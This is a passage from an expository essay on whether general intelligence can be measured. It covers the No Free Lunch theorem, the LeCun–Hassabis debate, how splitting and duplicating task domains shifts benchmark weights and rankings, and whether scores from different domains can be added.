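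## Does the No Free Lunch theorem rule out general intelligence?

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case for specialized AI with the No Free Lunch theorem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that people often cite such theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm can exist. The theorem compares problem-solving methods when every possible problem counts equally, so it also applies to a measure of intelligence that gives all problems the same weight to avoid choosing weights.

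### The theorem and its conditions

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search, which means looking for a good option by trying options one at a time. A baker looking for the best oven setting, for example, bakes a loaf, tastes it and picks the next setting. In their framework, a problem is a function that assigns a value to every option, and a search algorithm is a rule that picks the next option on the basis of the values found so far. The theorem has four conditions:

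- There are finitely many options and finitely many possible values.
- The algorithm never tries the same option twice, or its repeated tries don't count.
- Its performance depends only on the values it finds and the order in which it finds them, so computing time doesn't matter.
- Every possible function has the same weight.

Under these conditions, any two algorithms perform equally well on average. The full result is stronger, and Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write it as an equation:

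Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Both sums run over all functions f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a finds in its first m tries, and c turns that list into a score. The term δ is 1 if the score is exactly k and 0 otherwise. Each side is therefore the number of functions on which its algorithm scores k, and the two numbers are equal for every possible score k.

The theorem implies that, averaged over all functions, a search for the highest value does equally well by moving towards higher values, moving towards lower values, or picking options at random. An algorithm that beats random search on some functions must do worse than random search on the rest.

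### Three boxes

A small example shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, and each contains either a coin (1) or nothing (0), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. One searcher opens the boxes from left to right. Another opens the middle box, then the right, then the left. The table shows how many boxes each searcher opens to find a coin.

| Contents (left, middle, right) | Left box first | Middle box first |
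|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | no coin | no coin |
| 0 0 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **11** |

If we leave out the row without a coin, both searchers open an average of 11/7 boxes, or about 1.57, to find a coin. In four cases they find one in the first box they open, in two cases in the second, and in one case in the third. A cleverer plan wouldn't help, because opening one box gives no information about the others. If the left box is empty, four functions are still possible. The middle box has a coin in two of them, and so does the right box.

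Counting wins instead of averaging doesn't produce a ranking either. The middle-first searcher is faster than the left-first searcher in three rows and slower in two. But a third searcher, who opens the right box, then the left, then the middle, beats the middle-first searcher by three rows to two and loses to the left-first searcher by the same margin, so none of the three beats both of the others.

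Unequal weights can break the tie. If the row 0 0 1 counts twice, the left-first searcher opens 1.75 boxes on average and the middle-first searcher about 1.63, so the middle-first searcher ranks higher. If 1 0 0 counts twice instead, the averages are 1.5 and 1.75, and the left-first searcher ranks higher.

Wolpert and Macready describe the general rule in geometric terms. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum of its performance on each function multiplied by that function's weight. An algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the weights, meaning that it performs well on the functions with the most weight. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the same kind of formula applies to learning from examples.

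### Equal weights over environments

Opening boxes is much simpler than acting in the environments of Legg and Hutter's measure, where an agent's actions can change what happens next. Hibbard proved a similar result for such environments, modelling each as a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of internal states. In each state, the agent's action determines the reward, the observation and the next state. He weighted all machines with the same number of states equally, valued early rewards against late ones in the same way for each of them, and required that no machine ever return to an earlier state.

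Every agent then gets the same intelligence score, the average of the possible rewards. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, every agent scores 0.5. Minds A and B from the earlier example would tie with each other and with a mind that acted at random.

The proof groups machines that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. No state occurs twice, so until the agent reaches that state, it has the same experience and behaves the same way in all of these machines, and it cannot tell which one it is in. Each possible reward is therefore equally common across the machines at every step, whatever the agent does.

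The ban on repeated states is essential. Suppose an environment lasts two rounds and has two buttons, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. If the second round is a new state, the buttons' rewards may change, so there are 16 ways to set the four rewards. An agent that presses the left button first, and presses it again only if it gave a reward of 1, earns a total of 1 on average. So does an agent that always presses the right button. If the second round returns to the first state, the rewards stay the same, so there are only four ways to set them. The first agent then earns 1.25 on average because it learns from the first round, while the second still earns 1.

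Equal weights can therefore distinguish between agents if the environments on the list repeat states. But Hibbard argues that banning repeated states is realistic, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning to exactly the same state. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. An equal average over all his machines gives no advantage to an agent that relies on resemblance, because resemblance is misleading as often as it is helpful. A measure that distinguishes between agents must favour some environments, either by giving them more weight or by leaving others out.

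### When the tie breaks

All algorithms also tie on some smaller sets of functions. Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley worked out which ones in 2001, and Igel and Toussaint call their result the sharpened theorem. If all functions in a set have equal weight, all algorithms tie on every measure of performance exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the options always produces another function in the set.

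The three functions with a single coin (0 0 1, 0 1 0 and 1 0 0) form a closed set, because moving the coin to another box always gives one of the three. Both searchers open two boxes on average. Without 1 0 0, the set is no longer closed, and the left-first searcher needs 2.5 boxes on average while the middle-first searcher needs 1.5.

Such sets are rare. A closed set must contain either all or none of the functions with a given number of coins. With three boxes there are four such groups, for zero, one, two and three coins. These groups combine into 15 closed sets, out of the 255 sets that the eight functions can form. With eight boxes, the formula in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* (Igel and Toussaint) gives 511 closed sets out of about 10^77.

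Rarity alone proves little, because the problems people face aren't a random selection of functions. Igel and Toussaint give a better argument, which relies on some options being close to each other. An oven that is one degree hotter bakes almost the same loaf. Shuffling the results among the settings could put a perfect loaf next to a burnt one, which doesn't happen in an ordinary oven. If a small change of option never causes the largest possible change in value, the set of functions isn't closed, and some algorithms can do better than others.

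Igel and Toussaint also extended the theorem to unequal weights. All algorithms tie if and only if any two functions that contain the same values in a different order have the same weight. For example, each of the three functions with a single coin could count ten times as much as any other function, and the searchers would still tie. But if someone chose the weights at random, the probability of a tie would be zero. Igel and Toussaint promise only the possibility of a "free appetizer", because the theorem doesn't show how much the algorithms' performance would differ.

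Wolpert and Macready had already considered the reply that real problems have structure. In their view, the existence of structure alone doesn't justify choosing one algorithm over another, since a different structure could favour a different algorithm. One has to know what the structure is and choose an algorithm that uses it.

### Free lunches from simplicity

Simplicity is the most general candidate for this structure. Lattimore and Hutter argue that it is unreasonable to assume equal weights. Even if the sky has been blue for 1,000 years, equal weights over all possible sequences of colours make it just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

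Lattimore and Hutter instead gave more weight to problems that a short program can describe, much as Legg and Hutter do with environments. In their setup, a learner sees the correct yes-or-no labels for most items on a list and has to guess the rest. If all problems have equal weight, every learner gets half of its guesses wrong on average, but with simplicity weights and a long enough list, some learner does better than that. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", and it guarantees only some improvement over chance.

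A sensible learner can fail on a simple problem if it sees unrepresentative examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe the 16 binary strings of four digits, each labelled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, all labelled 0, will probably conclude that the label is always 0, and will then get the other eight wrong. With randomly chosen examples, it would probably find the right rule.

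Simplicity helps less with search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved that simplicity weights break the tie between search algorithms once there are enough options. Suppose one of a million boxes contains a coin. "The first box" is a short description of where the coin is, but specifying a typical box by its number takes about 20 bits. The function that puts the coin in the first box therefore gets much more weight than one that puts it in a typical box. Search algorithms tie only if functions that contain the same values in a different order have equal weight, so the tie fails here.

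But Everitt and colleagues also proved that, for any algorithm, the average number of boxes it must open still grows in proportion to the number of boxes. The cause is these same functions with a single coin, which they compare to a needle in a haystack. The functions are all fairly simple to describe, but the coin is hard to find because opening an empty box only rules out that box. If the coin is equally likely to be in any box, a searcher has to open about half of them on average. If these functions also make up a thousandth of the total weight, a search through a million boxes would take at least 500 tries on average, and a search through two million would take at least 1,000. The true share may be far smaller, and Everitt and colleagues warn against being too gloomy. Different algorithms may still perform very differently.

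Whether real problems tend to be simple is an empirical question, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so an average over all possible datasets is almost entirely an average over noise. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real collections of images and tables, most of these sets of labels took up far less space than random labels would.

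They also tested whether different domains share the same kind of structure. They gave neural networks designed to recognize images tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, converted into pictures in which neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still made good predictions about new cases, and the researchers proved limits on their error rates that accounted for most of this success. This is good evidence that one learner can use structure that very different domains share. It doesn't cover every domain, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find patterns.

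This success doesn't contradict the theorem. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. Neural networks predict the answers of simple functions better than chance, but on average over all 2^128 such functions they do exactly as well as chance, so they must do worse than chance on some of the others. Doing worse on those functions matters only if people need to predict them.

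### LeCun and Hassabis

Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about which problems count. LeCun said at an event in Paris that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He later went further in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a podcast interview released on 15 December 2025, saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's belief that they are general is "simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that one of his examples was chess, which he thinks people are terrible at because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

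Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that the No Free Lunch theorem means any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said that human brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines, and that such systems can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)".

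The theorem supports LeCun only if general intelligence means outperforming other minds on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. Nobody has general intelligence in that sense. But a person, a chess program and a coin toss all do equally well by that standard, so the theorem gives no reason to call people more specialized than anything else. If general intelligence instead means doing well at a wide range of the tasks that actually come up, LeCun needs evidence about people. Losing to a computer at chess is weak evidence about how many other things a person can do.

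Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, later replied that they weren't confusing the two terms, because people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they argue, its limited memory, time and attention mean that people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is true if all possible functions count equally. But almost all of those functions have no pattern, so learning one would mean memorizing a long list of random values. Leaving them out could make the share of problems people can handle much larger, so that share depends on how the problems are weighted.

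Goldfeder and colleagues also explain the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, since Wolpert and Macready's theorem does not depend on the resources that computing uses and would apply even to a mind with unlimited energy. The energy argument is weaker if skills overlap, because what a system learns for one task can help with others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this happens when tasks share structure, but point out that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each. Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a given set of tasks.

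Hassabis needs a different premise, that a system able to run any program can also learn anything computable. Taken literally, this is false. For any program that learns to predict the next digit in a binary sequence, someone could write a second program that runs a copy of the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. Everitt and colleagues use a similar method to construct the worst possible function for any given search program. A universal computer could run another program that predicts the sequence correctly, but the first program would have to find it.

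The Turing machine argument would also make an ordinary laptop with enough extra memory as general as a brain, even without learning software. Hassabis offers better evidence when he points out that people invented chess, modern science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This suggests that abilities suited to one set of problems can be useful for many others. This argument requires only that many real problems have enough in common for the same abilities to help, not that people can learn everything.

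The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of broad ability. It shows that weighting all possible problems equally can't rank minds, so anyone who wants a ranking has to decide which problems count more. It doesn't show which weights are right, or that strength in one real domain must come with weakness in another. For example, if 0 0 1, 0 1 0 and 0 1 1 were the only arrangements of coins that occurred, the middle-first searcher would be faster every time. It would still be slower on 1 0 0 and 1 0 1, but those arrangements wouldn't occur.

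## What counts as one domain: splitting, merging and duplication

Problems have to be listed before they can be weighted, and dividing that list into domains already affects the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues gave memory 30 percent of their score by listing it as three equal domains out of ten. This would matter less if a neutral test could show when two tasks belong to one domain. There are at least four candidate tests, but the results of each depend on more than the tasks themselves.

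### Four tests for separate domains

The most familiar way to separate domains is by content. Language tasks involve words and spatial tasks involve shapes, so they look like different domains. But content can always be described more finely, so a list based on it depends on the words its author uses to describe the tasks. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* gives the example of reasoning about blue cars and reasoning about red cars. Hardly anyone would count these as two domains, because nearly every method that works for one also works for the other.

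Another test is whether scores vary independently. If the minds that do well on one benchmark always do well on another, the second benchmark adds little. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, checked this for 51 AI models and 12 benchmarks of the visual and spatial skills that robots need, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Two pairs of benchmarks had correlations above 0.8. In one pair, both benchmarks require the model to point to a place in an image, so the content test would probably merge them too. In the other pair, which had a correlation of 0.88, one benchmark covers spatial relations from the viewer's own position and the other covers skills such as judging depth and counting objects, so the content test might keep them apart.

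These correlations depend on who took the tests. Psychologists identify human abilities in a similar way, but from people's scores, so their list may not suit machines. The correlations also depend on what the researcher holds constant. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general ability from nine other benchmarks. After they removed its influence, the average correlation among the 12 benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25. Low correlations can also come from noise. A test on which everyone guessed would correlate with no other test, so it would look like a separate domain.

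Domains can be separated by whether skill at one transfers to another. Arbital calls two domains separate if a mind can learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing how to reason about the other. This depends on the kind of mind and on what it already knows. People who expect engineers' skills to come from general learning methods will see designing cars as close to proving theorems. People who are more impressed that the Go program AlphaGo can't drive a car will expect these domains to be far apart. Arbital therefore calls a claim about closeness a "theory-laden assertion" in all but the easy cases.

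How far gains in one domain carry over to another can depend on how the learner was trained. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared language models that had received extra training in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement, which rewards successful attempts, carried their gains over to other subjects much better than models trained to imitate examples, which often got worse at tasks outside mathematics. Mathematics and conversation could therefore look like closely related domains in one model and separate domains in another, even if both models had the same starting point. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says the extent of this transfer is still actively debated.

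Some researchers use transfer to define a numerical distance between tasks. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) defines the distance from one task to another as how hard the second is to learn after the first. This distance can differ by direction, because a simple task is easier to learn after a complex one than the reverse. *Task2Vec* (2019) offers two distances, a symmetric one for similarity of meaning and an asymmetric one for choosing which trained model to start from. *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks* (2020) points out that the distance depends on the process of transfer. Whichever distance is used, someone still has to decide how close two tasks must be to count as one domain.

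| Test | Two tasks belong to one domain if | The answer also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Content | they have the same subject matter | who describes the tasks, and how finely |
| Scores | minds that do better at one do better at the other | which minds took the tests |
| Transfer | learning one largely teaches the other | the learner, its training and its earlier knowledge |
| Distance | they are close enough | the measure of distance and the cutoff |

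Correlation and transfer can also lead to different conclusions. Children's scores in spelling and arithmetic may rise together because schools teach both, although learning to spell doesn't teach anyone to multiply. The two subjects would then count as one domain by correlation but two by transfer. Which test is better depends on the purpose. Correlations are enough for predicting results from as few tests as possible, but finding out what a mind could learn next requires evidence about transfer.

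### Listing the spatial tasks twice

How tasks are divided into domains can reverse a ranking. Mind A scored 8 in language and 2 in spatial tasks, and mind B scored 4 and 5. If the scores are added with equal weight, A leads 10 to 9. Suppose the test designer lists spatial tasks twice, perhaps as "mental rotation" and "map reading", and each mind gets the same score in both. B then leads 14 to 12.

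| Weights for language and spatial tasks | Mind A | Mind B |
|---|---|---|
| One spatial domain: 1/2, 1/2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Two spatial domains, all equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Two spatial domains that share the old weight: 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 5 | 4.5 |

With three equally weighted domains, B takes the lead, although the test contains no new information about either mind. If the two spatial domains share the weight the single spatial domain had before, A leads again.

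The duplicate doesn't have to be exact. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example in which a slightly altered copy of one task turns the order of three agents upside down:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Near-copy of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
| Agent 2 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
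| Agent 3 | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

Real test suites have the same problem. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each of their two highly correlated pairs of benchmarks into one, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places in the ranking. One model trained for robotics fell nine places, and GPT-4o rose nine. They don't present the new order as the correct one, since merging the pairs "is itself a choice". But their result shows that a model's rank depended partly on how often the suite tested the same skill.

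They also tried dropping duplicates instead of merging them. They built a list one benchmark at a time, valuing each candidate by multiplying the spread of the models' scores on it by the share of its variation that the benchmarks already on the list couldn't predict, and adding the one with the highest value. One pointing benchmark had the second-widest spread, but they passed over it three times because its near-duplicate was already on the list. By their measure of value, four benchmarks provided 78.5 percent as much as all twelve. This method saves effort but, like item response theory, ignores any skill on which the current models don't differ.

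### Dividing a score and repeating it

Dividing a test into parts doesn't change anyone's total if the parts also divide its points. Suppose the spatial test is worth 10 points and becomes two tests worth 5 points each. A's 2 points become 1 and 1, B's 5 become 2.5 and 2.5, and A still leads by 10 points to 9 overall. But if someone rescales each part to 10 points, the spatial score counts twice. A then gets 2 and 2, B gets 5 and 5, and B leads by 14 to 12.

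This suggests that when a domain in an average is split into parts, the weights of the parts should add up to the weight of the whole. The rule also works when a mind's scores in the parts differ. If B's 5 is the average of a 7 in mental rotation and a 3 in map reading, weights of 1/4 each contribute 2.5 points, the same as the single score did with a weight of 1/2. If mental rotation made up 80 percent of the original test, it needs a weight of 0.4 and map reading needs 0.1 instead.

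The rule protects an average but not every other way of combining scores. Under a geometric mean, for example, splitting a 5 into a 10 and a 0 would reduce the total to zero. The rule also does not fix the domain's total weight. A designer who discovers that map reading and mental rotation are distinct and equally important abilities may have a good reason to give spatial tasks more weight than before. The rule only requires the designer to give such a reason, because relabelling alone should not raise the weight.

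People who set weights by judgment tend to break this rule. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, described using three to six attributes. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests that this happens because people start with equal weights in each part of the list and then adjust them too little. An experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that dividing an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. Still, this work gives a reason to distrust equal weights that a designer defends as neutral, because they may mostly reflect the designer's starting point.

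### The same problem in probability

Probability theory has an older version of this problem. Under the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities gives them equal probabilities. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* applies this to an object of unknown colour. The object is either red or not red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2. These add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of colours that exclude each other can't add up to more than 1.

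One reply is to divide the possibilities as finely as one can and treat only the smallest cases as equal. A die has six faces, so "six" gets a probability of 1/6 and "not six" gets 5/6. This works because a die has an obvious smallest division. Tasks have no such division, since someone can split spatial tasks into map reading, map reading into city maps and mountain maps, and so on. Counting every question equally wouldn't help either, because a domain's weight would then depend on how many questions someone had written for it.

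The comparison also supports the rule about parts and wholes. The probability that the object is dark blue or light blue must equal the probability that it is blue, however many shades one names. Under the rule, the weights of a domain's parts likewise add up to the weight of the whole. But the colour assignments are contradictory only because one person has to hold them all at once. Two designers who divide their lists differently have made two measures without contradicting themselves, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

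### Letting an opponent choose the weights

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a method that adjusts for duplicates without anyone having to find them. It treats evaluation as a game between two imaginary players. The agent player picks a mind, or a random mixture of minds, to get a high score, and the task player picks the weights to make that score as low as possible. The measure uses the weights from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone.

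For A and B, the task player gives language a weight of 3/7 and spatial tasks 4/7. Both minds then score about 4.57. At any other weight, one of them would score more, and the agent player would pick that one. If the designer lists spatial tasks twice, the task player can split their weight between the two copies but gains nothing by doing so. Among the equally good splits, Balduzzi and colleagues select the most even one, which gives each copy 2/7. The totals stay the same, as they would with a hundred copies.

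The method is attractive because designers could include every available task without worrying about overlap. Balduzzi and colleagues tried it on published results for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the programs had appeared superior to people because too many of the games suited the programs.

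The drawback of this protection is that the weights depend on which minds are tested. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) applied Nash averaging to eight programs on the same 54 games, and only four games received any weight. When they added a human and a player that acts at random, four games again received weight, but only Breakout was in both sets. On eight tasks for language models, Nash averaging put 86.5 percent of the weight on online shopping, the one task where GPT-4 didn't come first, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

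In the small example, adding a mind D that scores 10 in language and 1 in spatial tasks breaks the tie between A and B, although neither has changed. The task player lowers the weight of language to 0.4, which gives B and D 4.6 each and A only 4.4. Without D, if B's spatial score falls from 5 to 3, both minds are worse at spatial tasks than at language. The task player then puts all the weight on spatial tasks, and B beats A by 3 to 2, so B has moved from a tie to the lead by getting worse. A measure of intelligence shouldn't allow this, so the protection against duplicates isn't enough to recommend Nash averaging as a general solution.

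Lanctot and colleagues also object that if copies of a task never change the result, there is "no mechanism to weight the importance of tasks". A hospital that cares twice as much about diagnosis as about scheduling can't express this by listing diagnosis twice. They prefer methods that treat each task as a voter and let the user decide how much each vote counts. In all of these methods, copies of a task can change the result, though in some, copies of a mind can't.

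This objection is decisive against Nash averaging for anyone who has views about importance, and Balduzzi and colleagues list the loss of control as a drawback. It is weaker against ignoring duplicates in general. The hospital can give diagnosis two thirds of the weight and divide that share among all the tests of diagnosis. Adding more of these tests then doesn't by itself give diagnosis more weight, and the weights still reflect the hospital's priorities. But the hospital has to recognize which tests measure diagnosis, a problem that Nash averaging avoids.

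*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the protection against copies but changes the task player's payoff. Two players each pick a language model and try to outscore each other, while a third picks the task and earns more the larger the gap between the two models' scores. Tasks therefore gain influence by separating good models instead of by being hard for everyone. A model's rating is the average change in a player's payoff from always picking that model instead of following the equilibrium. Ratings can't rise above zero, and the models that would lower the payoff least rank highest.

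Minds A and B are rated −0.5 and −1, whether the designer lists spatial tasks once or twice. A ranks first under this method because its 4-point lead in language is larger than B's 3-point lead in spatial tasks. Under Nash averaging, the same two minds tie. Two methods that both protect against duplicates can therefore rank the same minds differently.

Marris and colleagues tested their ratings on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared first place. Each stood out at a different task, such as writing code or summarizing. Marris and colleagues think the tie matches how people read such results, because ranking models with different strengths requires further assumptions. A model that was best at every task would still come first. This is a sensible way to report uneven strengths, but it can leave models with different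 strengths tied, and those are the models people most want ranked.

### Sharing weight among similar tasks

Both of these methods find duplicates through the minds' scores. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, ignore the scores and start from the distances between tasks. They ask which rules for turning distances into weights are reasonable, and they settle on five conditions:

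- Every task gets some weight.
- Tasks in symmetrical positions get equal weights.
- Tasks that are almost identical get almost equal weights.
- Moving the tasks slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of a task has almost no effect on the weights of distant tasks.

A stronger condition, called class continuity, requires that when near-copies replace a task, their combined weight stay close to the original's. This extends the rule about parts and wholes to parts that are only nearly the same. It conflicts with the other conditions, even though it looks natural.

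Berriaud and Wattenhofer show the conflict with four points in space, which can stand for one language task and three spatial tasks. Suppose the spatial tasks are much closer to each other than to the language task. Under class continuity, they count as near-copies of one task, so by symmetry language gets about 1/2 and the three share the other half. Now suppose that one of the three is a maze and the other two are mental rotation tasks that are much closer still to each other. The rotation tasks then count as copies of one task, so the maze gets about 1/4 and each rotation task about 1/8, however close all three are. The maze therefore has twice the weight of a task almost identical to it, which violates the condition on near-copies. If the three tasks formed an equilateral triangle instead, symmetry would give each of them 1/6, even though the two arrangements can be arbitrarily close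 to each other.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep fairness to near-copies and give up class continuity. That seems right if small differences between tasks might be measurement error. But then the rule about parts and wholes can't hold exactly at every scale. The rule works when someone has already decided what the whole is, and the conflict appears when a method has to find nested wholes from distances alone.

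They then construct weights that meet all five conditions. They draw a ball of some fixed radius around each task. Each point inside at least one ball counts as one vote, split equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's weight is its share of all the votes. Tasks with overlapping balls split the votes in the overlap, so they get less weight than an isolated task.

The calculation is simple if the tasks lie on a line. Put language at 0, and put two spatial tasks at 10 and 10.5. On a line, a ball of radius 1 is an interval that extends 1 unit in each direction:

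- The language interval runs from −1 to 1 and shares nothing, so language gets 2 units of votes.
- The spatial intervals run from 9 to 11 and from 9.5 to 11.5. Each has 0.5 units to itself and half of the 1.5 units that they share, which makes 1.25.
- The total is 4.5 units, so the weights are 0.444 for language and 0.278 for each spatial task.

If A scores 2 and B scores 5 in both spatial tasks, A leads with 4.67 to 4.56. With a radius of 0.5, the spatial intervals overlap less. The weights become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and B leads with 4.6 to 4.4. Other radii give these results:

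| Radius | Weight of language | Weight of both spatial tasks together | Mind A | Mind B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 4.40 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 4.67 | 4.56 |
| 4 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 4.91 | 4.52 |
| 20 | 0.398 | 0.602 | 4.39 | 4.60 |

A leads only for radii between 0.75 and about 11.8. The weights approach 1/3 each both at a very small radius, where the method treats the tasks as three separate domains, and at a very large one, where it treats them almost as copies of a single task. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also note that equal weights in general can mean that all tasks are equally different, that all are alike, or that they are arranged symmetrically. A designer who chooses equal weights to avoid taking a position is therefore still making one of these assumptions without stating which.

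The ball method improves on sorting tasks into fixed groups because moving a task slightly barely changes the weights. If a designer instead merged all tasks less than 0.5 apart, moving the second spatial task from 10.51 to 10.49 would raise the weight of language from 1/3 to 1/2.

Someone still has to choose the distances and the radius. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the user and refer to research on transfer, including *Task2Vec*. Their method needs a distance that is the same in both directions, so a designer who starts from an asymmetric measure of transfer would have to make it symmetric, for instance by averaging the two directions. They also allow an average over many radii, which avoids relying on a single one but requires a weight for each. For A and B, the choice between a radius of 0.5 and 1 determines to what extent two similar spatial tasks count as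 one domain, and therefore which mind ranks first.

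## Can scores from different domains be added?

Designers who agree on the domains and their weights can still get different rankings if they use different units. With a weight of one half on each domain, mind A (8 in language, 2 in spatial tasks) leads mind B (4 and 5) by 5 to 4.5. If the spatial test gave two points for each right answer instead of one, A's spatial score would be 4 and B's would be 10, and B would lead by 7 to 6. Doubling the spatial weight instead would produce the same totals, so the weights in effect set how many points in one domain count as much as a point in another.

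The usual remedy is to put all tests on one range, for example by giving the lowest scorer in each domain 0 and the highest 1. But then the unit depends on who takes the tests. If only A and B take them, each gets a 1 and a 0, so they tie however large their leads are in each domain. If mind C joins them, with 1 in language and 3 in spatial tasks, A still gets 1 and 0, but B gets 0.43 and 1. B's average is then 0.71 and A's is 0.5, although their original scores haven't changed.

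### Bits as a common unit

Optimization power seems to avoid this problem, because each additional bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Bits can also be added when the tasks are independent. Suppose A's 8 and 2 are bits, so its results are among the best 1/256 in language and the best 1/4 in spatial tasks. Then only 1/256 × 1/4 = 1/1,024 of the combined outcomes are at least as good in both, which is 10 bits. B's results give 1/16 × 1/32 = 1/512, or 9 bits. An exact copy of a task adds nothing, because it doesn't make the share any smaller.

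However, this sum counts only combined outcomes that are at least as good in both tasks. A mind might also prefer an outcome that is slightly worse in language and much better in spatial tasks. Including such outcomes makes the share larger and the number of bits smaller. Deciding which ones to include requires deciding how much gain in one domain makes up for a loss in the other, which is the weighting problem.

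Bits also depend on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose the spatial task is to design a chair, both minds want the same kind of chair, and there are 1,024 possible designs. Of these, 256 are at least as good as A's and 32 are at least as good as B's. Adding designs worse than both raises both scores equally. But adding 1,024 mediocre designs, better than A's and worse than B's, lowers A's spatial score from 2 bits to about 0.7 and raises B's from 5 to 6. B then leads by 10 to 8.7 overall. Someone could add that many designs by drawing finer distinctions among mediocre chairs.

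### What each kind of scale permits

Whether addition makes sense depends on how much information the scores carry. Places in a race show only order. Degrees Celsius have equal intervals, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Lengths also have a true zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another.

| What the scores show | Changes that lose no information | Rules whose ranking survives those changes |
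|---|---|---|
| Order only | Any stretching that keeps the order | Dominance, or a vote among domains |
| Equal intervals | A new zero or a new unit | A weighted sum, if the weight changes to offset the new unit |
| Equal intervals and a true zero | A new unit | A geometric mean |

An arbitrary zero doesn't affect comparisons between totals, because adding 10 to everyone's language score raises every total equally. But stretching the gaps between scores can change who leads. If the spatial test shows only order, its scores of 2 and 5 could just as well be 2 and 9, and B would lead by 6.5 to 5.

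### Ranks instead of averages

Designers who trust only the order of the scores can combine ranks. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, recommend adding up each system's ranks across tasks, a method known as the Borda count. They simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and multiplied the scores on one task by a constant, which doesn't change the ranks. Doubling the scores gave the ranking by average score an error above 90 percent when the systems were close in ability. When they were further apart, the scores had to be multiplied by seven to produce an error that large.

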